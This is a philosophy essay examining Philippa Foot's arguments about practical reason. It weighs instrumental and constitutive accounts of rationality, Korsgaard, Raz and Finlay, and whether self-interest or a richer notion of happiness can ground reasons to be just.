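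A self-interest theorist can use this difference to accept Foot's judgement about smoking and reject her judgement about the SS. This position is consistent and probably common. But he can't defend it just by saying that the lungs are the smoker's own, since the smoker doesn't care about them any more than the boy cares about the people he will help to kill. He has to explain why the smoker's future suffering gives the smoker a reason whatever he now wants, if the suffering of the boy's victims gives the boy none.

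## Instrumental and constitutive accounts of practical rationality

Suppose a woman intends to catch the last train home. She knows she has to leave now, and nothing is stopping her, but she stays in her chair. Foot and nearly all her opponents would call this irrational. They disagree about whether practical rationality requires anything more than taking the means to one's ends. Foot's smoker takes effective means to his ends, so if nothing more is required, Foot cannot call him irrational.

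Quinn argued that a rationality confined to means would not deserve the authority people give it. Other critics argue that such a rationality could not exist on its own, or that further standards are "constitutive" of acting or of acting well. They use "constitutive" for several different ideas, only one of which Foot needs.

### A modest claim and a strong one

Modest instrumentalism holds that taking suitable means to one's ends is part of practical rationality, while strong instrumentalism holds that it is all of practical rationality. Foot accepted only the modest claim.

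According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), there is considerable agreement that something has gone wrong when a person intends an end, believes she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. The belief condition matters because a person need not now intend everything she expects to do in achieving her end. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth knows that it will hurt, but she need not intend to cause pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. She does have to intend to use her instruments. A new doctoral student knows she will one day have to submit final paperwork, but she isn't irrational if she doesn't yet intend to do so.

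Even this wording does not imply that people ought to take the means to their ends. Suppose a tyrant intends to stay in power and believes he can do so only by intending to kill his rival. It would be absurd to conclude that he ought to intend the murder, since he could also become coherent by giving up power. If a madman wants a nuclear war and presses the button that will start one, his attitudes are coherent, but he may have no reason at all to press it. So the modest claim is about coherence among a person's attitudes, whereas Foot was asking what reasons the smoker has.

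The strong claim is harder to state precisely. It can't mean that a mismatch between ends and means is the only kind of practical incoherence, because someone who intends to spend Saturday in Leeds and also in Paris, knowing she can't do both, is incoherent too. It also can't mean that the only truth about reasons is that they pass from ends to means, because then there would be no reasons for ends to pass to means.

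The strong claim is better understood as Fehige's doctrine that reason can criticize our means but not our ends, except where pursuing one end affects how far we achieve the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who call instrumental rationality the only kind are sometimes just asserting a desire-based theory of reasons. In that form, the strong claim is the same as the present-desire theory.

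A few philosophers go to the opposite extreme. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* cites Aurel Kolnai and Bernard Williams for the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. On this view, working out which train will get me home is ordinary reasoning about facts, and I reason practically only when I ask whether to go home.

### An evening with a friend

Suppose Nora spends an evening with her friend Sam. An instrumentalist might say she did so because she was lonely and expected his company to cheer her up. On this account, the evening matters for an effect she could in principle get another way. If a film would cheer her up just as much, she has just as much reason to watch it.

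But perhaps Nora's end is to keep up her friendship with Sam. Spending time together is part of what their friendship consists of, just as playing a particular bar is part of playing a sonata. It doesn't produce the friendship in the way that flicking a switch produces light. A pill that gave Nora and Sam warm feelings and false memories of the evening would be no substitute. In this first sense of "constitutive", an act can be part of an end instead of causing it.

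Christine Korsgaard and J. David Velleman mean something different when they call a norm constitutive. They defend forms of constitutivism, the view that certain norms bind anyone who acts, because conforming to them, or at least trying to, is part of what acting is. Suppose Nora has decided to visit Sam and the only bus leaves in five minutes. For Korsgaard, deciding to go commits her to catching the bus, and if she stays at home while still intending to go, she falls short as an agent. The same norm would apply if she had decided to burgle his flat. Velleman starts from the idea that people who act are trying to make sense of themselves, so it counts against an action if Nora could not understand why she was doing it.

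Foot's own account concerns what it takes to act well as a human being. Suppose Sam's father has just died and Sam has asked Nora to come. She is tired, would prefer to stay in, and isn't thinking about the future of the friendship. Foot would say that Sam's grief is a reason for her to go, and that a person who couldn't see this would have a defect of the will. Michael Thompson, whose work on how we describe living things influenced Foot, holds that we judge an individual organism by reference to its life form. On an account like theirs, reasoning well about what to do is part of being a good human being, much as seeing well is part of being a good owl.

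These readings can all be true of the same evening. Nora might go to cheer herself up, help sustain a friendship, take the bus her plan requires and respond to Sam's grief. The readings differ about what happens if her desires change. If she stops wanting company, the instrumentalist's reason disappears. If she stops caring about the friendship, any reason that depended on her having it as an end disappears too. The norm about the bus remains, but no longer applies to her once she gives up the plan. Foot's account is the only one on which Sam's grief still counts in favour of going when Nora doesn't want to go and hasn't decided to.

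### Aristotle on deliberation

Aristotle can sound like an instrumentalist. In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he remarks that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. In W. D. Ross's translation, we deliberate "not about ends but about means". But the Greek phrase that Ross translates as "means" refers more broadly to things that are "towards" an end, which could include parts of the end as well as its causes. David Wiggins relied on this in "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1975–6) to argue that Aristotle left room for reasoning about what an end consists in.

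Aristotle compares someone deliberating with someone analysing a geometrical construction. A geometer who wants to construct a square on a given line works backwards until he reaches a line he can draw straight away. The line he draws may be a side of the square, and so part of the square rather than a cause of it. Aristotle himself used the comparison to make a point about order, that the last step in the analysis is the first in the construction. So the comparison fits Wiggins's reading but does not prove it.

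If Wiggins is right, much deliberation is about what would count as achieving an end rather than what would cause it. Nora may want to be a good friend to Sam this week and wonder whether that means visiting him or leaving him in peace. Knowing the effects of each choice will help, but she also has to decide what would count as being a good friend to a grieving man.

An instrumentalist can accept much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that philosophers often count whatever helps to bring about an end as a means, including the end's own parts. Nora also began with an end that she didn't reach by reasoning. The case is harder for the instrumentalist if her end is vague and she makes it precise by asking which kind of friendship is worth having, because she then seems to be judging ends as well as finding means. The instrumentalist could reply that she is only discovering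 what she would want after more thought.

The idea that acts can be parts of ends doesn't help Foot against the man who smokes. If he wanted to live a good life, we could tell him that health is part of one. But he has no present end that health would be part of, and Foot's argument depends on his having none.

### Korsgaard and the man who feared needles

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008, first published in 1997), Korsgaard argues that nobody can be required to take the means to her ends unless there are also ends she is required to have. If this is right, instrumentalists can't keep the requirement about means while rejecting every requirement about ends.

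Her example is Howard, who is in his thirties and needs a course of injections now if he is to live past fifty. He refuses because he has a horror of injections. He has no secret wish to die young, and without this horror he would accept the treatment. Most people would think he is making a terrible mistake, but it is hard to find an instrumental principle that he violates. Avoiding needles is one of his ends, and refusing the injections is an excellent means to it. To convict him of instrumental irrationality, we would have to say that living past fifty is also his end, even though he won't do what it requires.

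Someone may answer that Howard really wants a long life. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, discusses the similar claim that a heroin addict doesn't really want heroin. If a woman mixes white vinegar with vermouth, thinking the vinegar is vodka, we can fairly tell her that she doesn't really want to drink it, because she is mistaken about what is in the glass. The addict need not have made any such mistake, and in the ordinary sense he obviously wants heroin. Korsgaard suspects that people who deny this have already judged his desire irrational and have hidden that judgement in the word "really".

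We can set out her argument against the strong claim like this:

1. A principle can require something of a person only if she could fail to do it.
2. If her ends are simply whatever she pursues, she can never fail to pursue them.
3. So the instrumental principle requires something of her only if she can have an end that she is failing to pursue.
4. She can have such an end only if she regards it as something she ought to pursue.
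5. So the instrumental principle depends on there being principles about which ends to pursue.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Suppose I say that my end is to learn Greek, but I never open the book. If my ends are whatever I pursue, then my end was to watch television, and I took the means to it very efficiently. Donald Hubin, who defends the Humean side, illustrates the charge in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001) with a king who commands only what will happen anyway, and so isn't ruling his subjects even though they never disobey.

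Korsgaard concludes in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that the instrumental principle "cannot stand alone". I think the first three steps of her argument are sound, but she then draws her conclusion too quickly. Intending something differs both from wanting it and from pursuing it. I might coherently want an expensive car without intending to do the kind of work that would pay for one. But the woman in her chair does seem to intend to catch the train, though she isn't doing anything about it. If so, she is failing to pursue an end she has, and we can explain this without supposing that she ought to have that end.

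The fourth step is also doubtful. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, notes that people are sometimes clever in pursuing ends they reject. A gambler may see nothing good in another night at the casino and still plan it carefully, inventing an excuse for his wife and taking cash so she won't see the charges on a card statement. If he knowingly left the cash at home while still intending to play, he would be instrumentally irrational, even though he never thought he ought to go.

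Even if everyone who has an end regards it as worth pursuing, the end may not be worth pursuing. The fifth step requires real principles about ends, but the fourth provides only a person's opinion about her own ends.

Korsgaard's discussion of Howard still helps Foot, because it shows that looking after one's own interests is not just instrumental rationality applied to one's desires as a whole, as many philosophers and economists assume. The instrumental principle does not require anyone to aim at the greatest satisfaction of her desires overall, or to prefer it to satisfying the desire she has now. Maximizing the total may mean sacrificing some desires completely, as Howard would have to sacrifice his wish to avoid needles. A self-interest theorist who calls Howard foolish relies on a principle about ends, which he has to defend. Foot and Quinn called the self-interest theory instrumentalist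 too, but it is not instrumentalist in Korsgaard's stricter sense.

A Humean can explain part of what seems wrong with Howard without any such principle. Howard wants to live past fifty, so he has a reason to get rid of his fear, perhaps by seeing a therapist. We can criticize him for not trying, even if his desires favour refusing the needle today. This is a good reply about Howard, but it doesn't work for the smoker, who has no present desire that caring about his health would serve.

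### Two Humean replies

James Dreier and Stephen Finlay both defend the Humean side, but they disagree about whether there is an instrumental requirement at all. Dreier thinks there is one, and that a Humean can accept it without accepting any others. His argument, in "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality" (1997), adapts a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to draw the conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first premises are true then the conclusion must be true, but the tortoise still won't draw the conclusion. He lacks the ability or willingness to infer anything from the premises he has, not another premise.

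If the woman who wants to catch the train were like the tortoise, she would have an end and know the means, but this would never move her to take them. Giving her a further desire to take the means to her ends wouldn't help, because she wouldn't take the means to satisfying that desire either. So the instrumental requirement can't rest on a desire. Dreier adds that nobody could give her a reason to do anything, since she would never act on it. He thinks this gives the instrumental requirement a special status that moral requirements don't have, and concludes that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons".

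Humeans can use Dreier's argument to answer the common complaint that once they accept one requirement that doesn't depend on desire, they have no principled ground for rejecting others. They could reply that the instrumental requirement is different because no one can respond to reasons at all without meeting it, whereas many people respond to reasons while caring nothing for morality.

But his conclusion goes further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that even if no one could have practical reasons without a disposition to take means, nothing follows about what a person has reason to do. Someone who, like Carroll's tortoise, could never draw a conclusion from premises would be hopeless at reasoning about facts, but her reasons for believing that it is raining can still include the rain she sees through the window. Similarly, the smoker needs to be able to take means to protect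 his lungs, but it doesn't follow that the danger to them gives him a reason only if he already has an end that protecting them would serve.

Finlay thinks the Humean should concede less. In *Against All Reason*, he argues that there is no instrumental requirement of reason. For there to be one, it must be reasonable to expect people to comply and possible for them not to, and he argues that no version meets both conditions.

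He starts with the rule that if someone desires an end, she ought to take the means, and then revises it several times. The rule can't cover means she has never heard of, so he limits it to those she believes necessary. It also can't simply require her to take those means, because sometimes it is more sensible to give up the plan, as when a man wants to give his wife a sapphire ring but could get one only by stealing it. Finally, the rule can't apply to everything she desires. Someone may long for world peace but believe that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population, and it would be unreasonable to insist that he either start killing people or stop valuing peace.

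Finlay ends with the rule that a person ought either to intend what she believes necessary for an end she intends or to stop intending the end. This rule seems entirely reasonable, but he thinks it is impossible to break. On his view, a person who intends an end is already set to do whatever she believes it requires. His example is a smoker who resolves never to smoke after a certain moment and later lights a cigarette. Finlay can't imagine him doing this knowingly while still intending to keep the resolution. The smoker has given up his end or replaced it with a resolution to stop after this cigarette. Or he may be deceiving himself, perhaps with the thought that the deadline hasn't yet passed in the Pacific time zone.

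Many weak-willed people are probably like this. Finlay claims that all of them must be, which is less convincing. John Broome describes a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that he has to leave through the window, but sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. Finlay would have to say that at some point the man stopped intending to live. If the only evidence for this is his failure to move, Finlay seems to have defined intention so that nobody could fail in the way Broome describes.

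Korsgaard also offers a version of the rule that concerns earlier resolutions, so people can certainly break it. She thinks that when I adopt an end, I make a kind of law for myself that still applies later, when I am tempted to give up. Finlay replies with the example of a child who resolves never to make her own children eat vegetables, and years later makes her daughter eat them. She never formally cancelled the resolution, but she isn't irrational to ignore it. The example shows that old resolutions don't always bind, though it doesn't show that dropping a resolution an hour later out of laziness is rational.

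Humeans often treat instrumental rationality as the part of practical reason that everyone understands, and demand that Foot explain prudence and justice in similar terms. If Finlay is nevertheless right, they can no longer do so, because there is no general requirement to take the means to one's ends. Finlay accepts this consequence and thinks Hume did too. *Against All Reason* instead proposes that each desire for an end gives rise to its own requirement to take the means. Finlay then needs to explain how a desire can do that, and Quinn's man with the radios suggests that a mere disposition to act is not enough.

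### Raz on reasons for means

Joseph Raz, like Finlay, denies that there is a special instrumental principle of rationality, but he doesn't think our reasons come from our desires. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), he holds that we have reasons to take the means to an end because the end is worth pursuing. Under what he calls the facilitative principle, if we have an undefeated reason to do something, we have a reason to follow any one of the possible plans that would make it easier to do.

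The principle doesn't mention anyone's ends. Raz imagines a woman, Annabel, who has a two-year-old and cares only about her career. Feeding the child is not one of her ends, but she has a reason to feed him, and it would be very odd to deny that she therefore has a reason to buy food. A would-be murderer can't give himself a reason to poison his victim by adopting the goal of killing him. So having an end is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a reason to take the means to it.

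Raz allows that there are instrumental reasons but denies that they are a distinctive kind of reason with a source of their own. He takes a similar view of rationality. A murderer who buys poison and then absent-mindedly leaves it on the bus is irrational in some way, even if we are glad he forgot it. But Raz thinks this is a failure of the ordinary capacity to respond to what one takes to be reasons, and that no separate instrumental principle is involved.

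Raz also thinks such failures are rarer than philosophers suppose. Replying to critics in *Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) describes a smoker who wants to quit, has failed twice with gradual plans, and now believes that only stopping at once will work. He is still smoking while he builds up the resolve to stop. Although he has an end, knows the necessary means, and doesn't yet intend to take them, he may not be irrational, because building up his resolve may help him succeed.

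Broome objects that the facilitative principle gives us too many reasons. If I have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, the principle gives me a reason to eat the lunch in front of me, but also a reason to kill myself, since either would prevent the hunger. Broome thinks I obviously have no reason at all to kill myself. Raz replies that there may be such a reason, but so heavily outweighed that mentioning it would be misleading. I find Raz's reply hard to believe, but the objection isn't a serious problem for his view of Annabel. Even someone who agrees with Broome can accept that reasons for ordinary means, such as buying food, come from the value of what those means lead to.

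If living past fifty would be good for Howard, Raz's account implies that he has a reason to have the injections, whatever his fear makes him want. The same goes for the smoker and his lungs. Foot could accept this. But Raz openly assumes that the value of things gives people reasons, which Humeans reject. He shows how reasons for means would work if Foot were right about ends, but not that she is right.

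### Agents and shmagents

Korsgaard thinks that anyone who acts is subject to standards that come with acting, and she wants to use these standards to avoid assuming that some ends are worth having. She compares this with building a house. A house that lets in the rain is a bad house, and judging it by how well it shelters people needs no further argument, because sheltering people is what makes it a house. In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) applies the idea to both of Kant's imperatives. To act is to make something happen, so an agent has to take effective means. Acting also means making it happen oneself, so she has to act on a principle of her own rather than just being pushed around by her impulses. Korsgaard thinks this second condition leads to the moral law.

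David Enoch's "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) asks why anyone should care about meeting these standards. Suppose someone tells Korsgaard that he would rather be a "shmagent", who does things much as agents do but lacks the aim that, according to her, makes them agents. If she replies that what he does won't count as action, he can answer that he doesn't mind. Enoch compares this with chess. Trying to checkmate one's opponent may be part of what it is to play chess, but that gives a person a reason to try only if she has some reason to be playing.

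Luca Ferrero's "Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency" (2009) replies that agency is unlike chess. People can do many things without playing chess, but everything they do, including taking up chess or giving it up, they do as agents. Someone can also step away from the board to ask whether the game is worth playing, but nobody can step outside agency to ask whether it is worth being an agent, because asking for reasons and weighing them is itself an exercise of agency. The shmagent who asks Korsgaard for a reason is therefore already acting as an agent, though he claims not to be one.

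Ferrero is right about this, and his point answers someone who actually presents himself as a shmagent and demands a reason. But Enoch's objection doesn't depend on such a person existing. He thinks that being unable to stop doing something is different from having a reason to do it well. If I were playing a game of chess that I could never leave, I might still have no reason to try to win. Ferrero can answer that agency, unlike chess, has no outside position from which a reason could be missing. This will convince someone who already thinks that reasons come from agency, but Enoch thinks they don't, and nothing in the reply forces him to change his mind.

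Constitutivism also has trouble explaining what is wrong with a single lapse. Korsgaard argues that if I always give in to timidity or idleness, I never really will anything, and so I don't exist as an agent. That may be true, but critics such as Niko Kolodny have pointed out that it is only a reason not to give in every time. The woman who misses her train once is still an agent, so the argument doesn't explain why she is irrational on that occasion.

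For Foot, the most important question is which norms the constitutive approach could support. Someone who never took means to anything would plausibly not be acting at all, but it is much less plausible that someone who gives no thought to his health at forty would not be acting. Foot's smoker can plan his smoking carefully, stick to his plans, and fully endorse his life. The boy who joins the SS without a qualm may be efficient and resolute. Korsgaard believes that such a boy can't fully make his principles his own, but she acknowledges that this requires a further proof, connecting principles we choose for ourselves with principles we could accept as laws for anyone. Without that proof, the standards that come with acting give no grounds for criticizing either the smoker or the boy.

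### What Foot needs

Foot doesn't need Korsgaard's kind of constitutivism, and it doesn't fit well with her late work. Norms that are constitutive of action would bind every possible agent. But one of the imaginary beings in Foot's "buddy system" could act as well as anyone, in Korsgaard's sense, while leaving the care of its lungs entirely to its buddy. Foot thought the human smoker was at fault because of what human beings need, so her account doesn't depend on how the dispute between Enoch and Ferrero is resolved.

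Foot can accept that acts are sometimes parts of ends, and this helps her describe friendship accurately. But it concerns only how an act relates to an end, and an instrumentalist can agree with it. It doesn't give the smoker a reason to adopt an end he doesn't have.

Foot's argument that the smoker refutes the present-desire theory needs only the judgement that he has a reason to stop, so it doesn't depend on any of these accounts either. She needs the idea that reasoning well is part of being a good human being when she tries to explain why he has that reason, and why the boy who joins the SS has a reason to refuse. This idea has the role in her account that the nature of action has in Korsgaard's, and it faces a version of Enoch's question. A man who admits that he is a defective human being may ask why that should matter to him. Foot can't use Ferrero's reply, even though the man can't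 stop being human. Asking for a reason may commit him to the standards of agency, but it doesn't commit him in the same way to the standards of a good human life.

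## Whether the agent's own welfare can ground reasons

A man is much less likely to ask why it should matter to him that he is going to be miserable than why it should matter that he is a defective human being. So an easier explanation of why Foot's smoker has a reason to stop is that smoking is bad for him. The self-interest theory extends this explanation to all reasons, by holding that a rational person aims at her own good over her whole life. Whether that is plausible depends on what "her own good" means.

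### Three meanings of "a good for the agent"

The agent's good may be her welfare, which is how well her life goes for her. It may be her being good as the kind of thing she is, as a brave and honest woman is a good human being. Or it may be her acting well on a particular occasion.

In *Natural Goodness*, Foot uses the example of a deer to separate welfare from being good of one's kind. Speed makes a deer a good deer, but in her example the swiftest deer runs ahead of the herd and falls into a hunter's trap. Lott (2018), in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, warns against concluding that excellence merely tends to benefit an animal and sometimes harms it. The trap harmed the deer by stopping it from living as deer do, and speed is one of the things that fit a deer for living that way.

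Someone could similarly say that if a tyrant imprisons a just man, it is the tyrant who has harmed him, not his own justice. That seems right, but it won't help a man who is still deciding whether to act justly. If he knows that he will go to prison for it, he knows that his life will go worse if he does it, whoever is to blame.

Lott also distinguishes having a sound capacity from exercising it. An elephant at the bottom of the Indian Ocean may have excellent lungs, but it can't breathe. Being good differs from acting well in the same way. An honest woman is still honest when she is asleep, and a habitual liar may tell the truth for once because a friend deserves to hear it.

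These meanings are easy to confuse. Someone might argue that acting justly is acting well, that acting well is a good for the agent, and that justice is therefore in her interest. Each step sounds reasonable, but the argument moves from acting well to welfare, which is what the self-interest theory is about.

### What the self-interest theory explains

On the self-interest theory, the smoker has a reason to stop because smoking will make his life worse. He has this reason even if he doesn't care about that now and wouldn't care if he vividly pictured a cancer ward. He also has it if smoking will kill him in his sleep before he can regret it, since he will lose many good years. Desire theorists had trouble with these cases, so the self-interest theory is the obvious next choice for someone who has given up the present-desire theory because of the smoker.

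But Foot's example of the smoker supports only part of the theory, which implies that a person's own good always gives her a reason, that every period of her life counts equally, and that nothing else gives her reasons. The example is good evidence that a person's own good gives her a reason. It doesn't show that every period counts equally, because Clare, who chose a pleasure of 10 despite a later illness of 100, was foolish if the illness deserved more than a tenth of its full weight. And an example about a man who neglects himself can't show that he has no reason to consider other people.

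The theory also needs an account of what makes a life go well. Parfit distinguished three kinds of account, on which welfare is pleasure, getting what one wants, or having certain things that are good for people whether or not they want them. If it is getting what one wants, a self-interest theorist has to say which desires count, and so faces the same difficulties as the futurist.

Foot was closest to the third kind of account. In "Euthanasia" (1977), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she denied that the value of a life to the person living it is a matter of how far pleasure exceeds pain. She also denied that just being alive is a good. She thought a life is a good to someone if it contains a minimum of basic human goods, such as work not far beyond their strength, the support of a family or community, more or less enough to eat, hopes for the future, and being able to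 lie down to rest at night. She offered this as a test of when life is still worth having. It isn't a full theory of welfare, but it is enough to explain why lung cancer is bad for a man who doesn't mind the prospect of it.

The self-interest theory does not imply that a rational person is always thinking about herself. Hooker (1986), in *Why Should I Be Moral?*, accepts what he calls the paradox of self-interest, which is that most people will have richer lives if they care about things other than their own good so strongly that they sometimes do what they know to be worse for themselves. A father who loved his children only as far as it benefited him would miss most of what is good about having children. So a self-interest theorist can recommend love and loyalty, and might hope to recommend justice in the same way.

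### Justice as a disposition that pays

In "Moral Beliefs" Foot tried to show that the agent's own welfare gives him reason to have a settled disposition to be just. An unjust man who wants the benefits of other people's trust has to hide what he is like from everyone around him, and Foot thought the vigilance this requires would be an enormous burden.

He also can't plan to be just until something important comes up. Suppose a man faces trial for a crime he didn't commit and could save himself by getting another innocent man convicted. A just man is not prepared to do this. If someone would do it for a large enough gain, he never had the virtue of justice. So people have to choose either to be just and accept a small risk of disaster, or not to be just at all.

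To use invented numbers, suppose other people's trust is worth 5 a year to a merchant for forty years, or 200 in all, and there is a one in a thousand chance that he will some day lose 1,000 by being just. His expected loss is 1, so being just is worth 199 to him. If he secretly intends to cheat in that one case, he can expect the full 200, as long as nobody can tell. But if people sense something and trust him even 2 per cent less, he loses 4 and ends up with 196. Foot's defence therefore works if other people can usually tell what someone is like.

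Hooker doubts that being fully just is in the agent's interest. He thinks most people would probably be better off with moral dispositions that did not always override their other motives. Foot could reply that such people would not really be just, but a self-interest theorist will then say that people are better off not being really just. Many merchants are honest in all their ordinary dealings and would give way only under extreme pressure. Their neighbours trust them completely because they never see them in that situation.

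Hooker also argues that moral dispositions other than benevolence benefit a person only if the prevailing code of his society requires them. This is a serious problem for Foot, because the people she most wanted to defend lived under the Nazis, and a young man who was incapable of taking part in atrocities could not expect the authorities to reward him.

By 1978 Foot was claiming much less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she then held that courage, temperance and wisdom benefit both the people who have them and others, but that justice and charity may benefit only others. She added that communities without justice and charity are apt to be "wretched places to live", citing Russia under the Stalinists and Sicily under the Mafia. This shows that everyone gains when other people are just, including a man who cheats them.

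### The tight corner

Foot called the hardest cases "the tight corner". In *Rationality and Goodness* she describes it as a situation in which morality requires something that conflicts with both the agent's desires and their long-term self-interest. The farm boy who refused to join the SS was in a tight corner, and so is the merchant if his luck runs out.

Suppose a merchant has already had most of the benefits of being trusted, and can now either act justly and lose 1,000 or act unjustly and keep it. Acting justly today is not in his interest, even though becoming a just man may have been. A self-interest theorist could reply that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition it was rational to acquire. David Gauthier defended a view of this kind.

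It can be in someone's interest to acquire a disposition without his having most reason to do everything it leads him to do. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* gives a good example, adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him completely irrational for a while, so that the robber can't influence him with threats. While drugged, he says that he loves his children and therefore asks the robber to kill them. Taking the drug was rational, and it may save the children, but his request is still irrational.

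Foot herself never gave an argument like this. Looking back on "Moral Beliefs", she said that her view had broken down over justice, because a just person must be ready to go against his own interests. Hacker-Wright's notes to the encyclopedia article report an objection to this explanation from Gavin Lawrence's "The Rationality of Morality" (1995). "Moral Beliefs" had already allowed that justice can be disastrous for the just person, and had defended it as a general policy anyway. Foot never argued that this kind of defence was mistaken, but only came to think that she did not have to provide one.

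Lawrence is right that Foot dropped her early defence without refuting it. But the drug example suggests she was right to drop it, at least as an answer to the person she later called the moral doubter. The doubter wants to know whether the farm boy, on the day he had to choose, had reason to refuse. Foot's early defence shows at most that he had reason, years before, to become someone who would refuse.

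Even when acting justly benefits the agent, the benefit seems to be the wrong reason for doing it. *Rationality and Goodness* mentions the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard, who would have insisted on this, and says that people have the virtue of justice only if they do just things for the right reasons. A just woman repays a loan because she owes the money. If she repaid it only because a good reputation is useful, her repayment would seem to be a sign of mere prudence.

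### The Letter-Writers

Foot returned to the subject in the sixth chapter of *Natural Goodness* because a claim about happiness posed a problem for her late view. Many philosophers have thought that happiness is the human good. If it is, pursuing it seems rational, and if some people can get it most easily by doing evil, then doing evil seems to be rational sometimes.

Foot considered a group she called the Letter-Writers, Germans whom the Nazis executed for opposing them. She partly invented them, drawing on real letters in the collection *Dying We Live*. The Letter-Writers chose to die, and Foot asked her readers to suppose that they could have gone home to their families if they had given up their opposition.

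Foot agreed that in one sense they sacrificed their happiness. They longed to be with their families, and there was nothing wrong with that longing. But she thought that in another sense they did not, because they could have got home only by going along with the Nazis, and they would not have counted what they got in that way as happiness. In words Lott quotes, happiness "was not something possible for them". She thought the same would be true even if a drug could have made them forget what they had done, so her claim did not depend on their feeling too guilty to enjoy family life.

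Foot concluded from cases like this that people sometimes use "happiness" to mean the enjoyment of good things, in pursuing and attaining right ends. She told Voorhoeve that happiness is a "protean concept" and that this was only one way of understanding it, but she thought we need this sense of the word if we say that happiness is the human good.

Foot supported this with the case of Frederick and Rosemary West, an English couple who abused and murdered girls and young women over many years. She asked Voorhoeve whether someone who had enabled the Wests to go on getting their horrible pleasures would have benefited them, and answered, "Surely not!" To benefit someone is to do something for his good, so we must already have an idea of a person's good that leaves out pleasures like theirs.

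The argument about the Wests is not very convincing. Perhaps we hesitate to say that the helper benefited them because the word "benefited" makes his help sound kind. In other cases we readily say that a wicked person benefited from something. When Brazil's supreme court refused in 1979 to extradite Gustav Wagner, the former deputy commander of a Nazi death camp, he plainly benefited from the ruling. People also speak of happiness in a way that has nothing to do with virtue. *Pleasure and Happiness* lists "unscrupulous but happy" among the things we can say about a man, next to "poor but happy".

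Foot can accept all this, since she claimed only that the richer idea of happiness is one of the ideas we have. The Letter-Writers are better evidence for it than the Wests. Most people can understand a man who says he would have no happiness to go home to if he gained his release by helping the Nazis, even if they suspect they would have gone home themselves.

### Whether a richer happiness rescues the theory

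The self-interest theory failed in the tight corner because it implied that people like the Letter-Writers had most reason to give in. In *Rationality and Goodness*, Foot limited this criticism to versions of the theory that equate a person's future good with happiness or satisfaction. A self-interest theorist might therefore adopt her richer idea of happiness. Giving in would not have made the Letter-Writers happy in that sense, so the theory would no longer imply that they should have given in.

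But refusing did not make them happy either, since it got them killed. Lott describes a less extreme case, in which a woman refuses to cooperate with a regime and it punishes her with years of solitary confinement and nothing to read. Her choice may be heroic, but Lott thinks her life is not happy even in the richer sense. A happy life in that sense consists in actively living well, and she can no longer do most of what this involves, such as listening to a friend. If happiness requires both virtue and tolerable circumstances, the Letter-Writers could not have had it whatever they chose. So their happiness gave them no reason either to go home or to refuse.

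To get the right answer, the theorist has to make virtue count for more. He could say that acting justly is such a large part of a person's welfare that no gain from injustice could make up for losing it. The theory would then imply that the Letter-Writers did what was best for them. But it is hard to see why anyone would believe this about welfare unless they were already sure that the Letter-Writers ought to have refused, so the claim seems to assume what it is meant to support.

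This version of the self-interest theory never conflicts with justice, but it can't explain why people have reason to be just, because we would have to know which actions are just before we could tell which enjoyments count as happiness. The reason to refuse to cooperate with the Nazis would have to be something else, such as what they were doing to people, and the claim about happiness would add little.

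The richer idea is still useful to Foot because she had already argued that justice gives people reasons, and wanted only to show that the old saying about happiness and the human good does not prove her wrong. For that, she needed only a sense of "happiness" in which the saying is true and wickedness can't produce it. She could also accept that the Letter-Writers lost a life that would have been happy if they could have had it honourably.

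Foot admitted to Voorhoeve that she had not adequately explained what makes happiness deep or superficial. She thought we understand a dying man who says he wasted much of his life on things that did not matter, and suggested someone who cared above all about being fashionable might end up saying this. A self-interest theorist can agree that such a life goes badly for the person who lives it. The example suggests that a person's good involves much more than pleasure, but it does not help with the case of people who face execution for acting justly.

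### Why now, if not why me?

Parfit developed a more general objection to the self-interest theory from a question of Sidgwick's. Someone asked to give up some of his own happiness for a stranger may well ask why he should. Sidgwick saw that a person can likewise ask why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one later.

Parfit compared three positions. On an impartial view, everyone has a reason to prevent suffering, regardless of whose it is or when it happens. On the present-aim theory, a person's reasons depend on who she is and what she cares about at the time of acting. The self-interest theory lies between them, because it makes a person's reasons depend on who she is but not on when she acts. Parfit therefore called it incompletely relative.

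A self-interest theorist is in the middle, so his reply to one side gives the other side an argument against him. Suppose an impartial moralist tells him that a stranger's pain gives him a reason to help. He replies that the pain is not his, and that he was asking what *he* has reason to do. Clare can then answer his advice about smoking in the same way, by saying that the illness is twenty years away, that she doesn't care about it, and that she was asking what she has reason to do *now*.

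The self-interest theorist may answer, as Sobel did, that reasons carry over from one time to another. But the moralist can then say, as Nagel did, that they also carry over from one person to another. Whatever the self-interest theorist says against one opponent seems to help the other. Parfit concluded that we should reject the self-interest theory, though the argument alone does not establish which of the other two theories we should prefer.

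The argument depends on a parallel between "I" and "now", which a self-interest theorist can question. David Brink, for example, has appealed to compensation. A woman who puts up with an hour at the dentist and has healthy teeth for ten years is compensated, because she receives the benefit herself. She would not be compensated if she suffered for an hour so that a stranger could have healthy teeth. So there is a reason to treat a person's whole life as a unit, but that reason does not apply to groups of people.

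This is a good answer to Clare. But it shows only that a person may lose something by helping a stranger and get nothing back, which the moralist never denied. He said that the stranger's pain gives her a reason to accept the loss. To reach the self-interest theory, we would have to add that nobody has reason to accept a loss without compensation, which is close to what the theory was supposed to establish.

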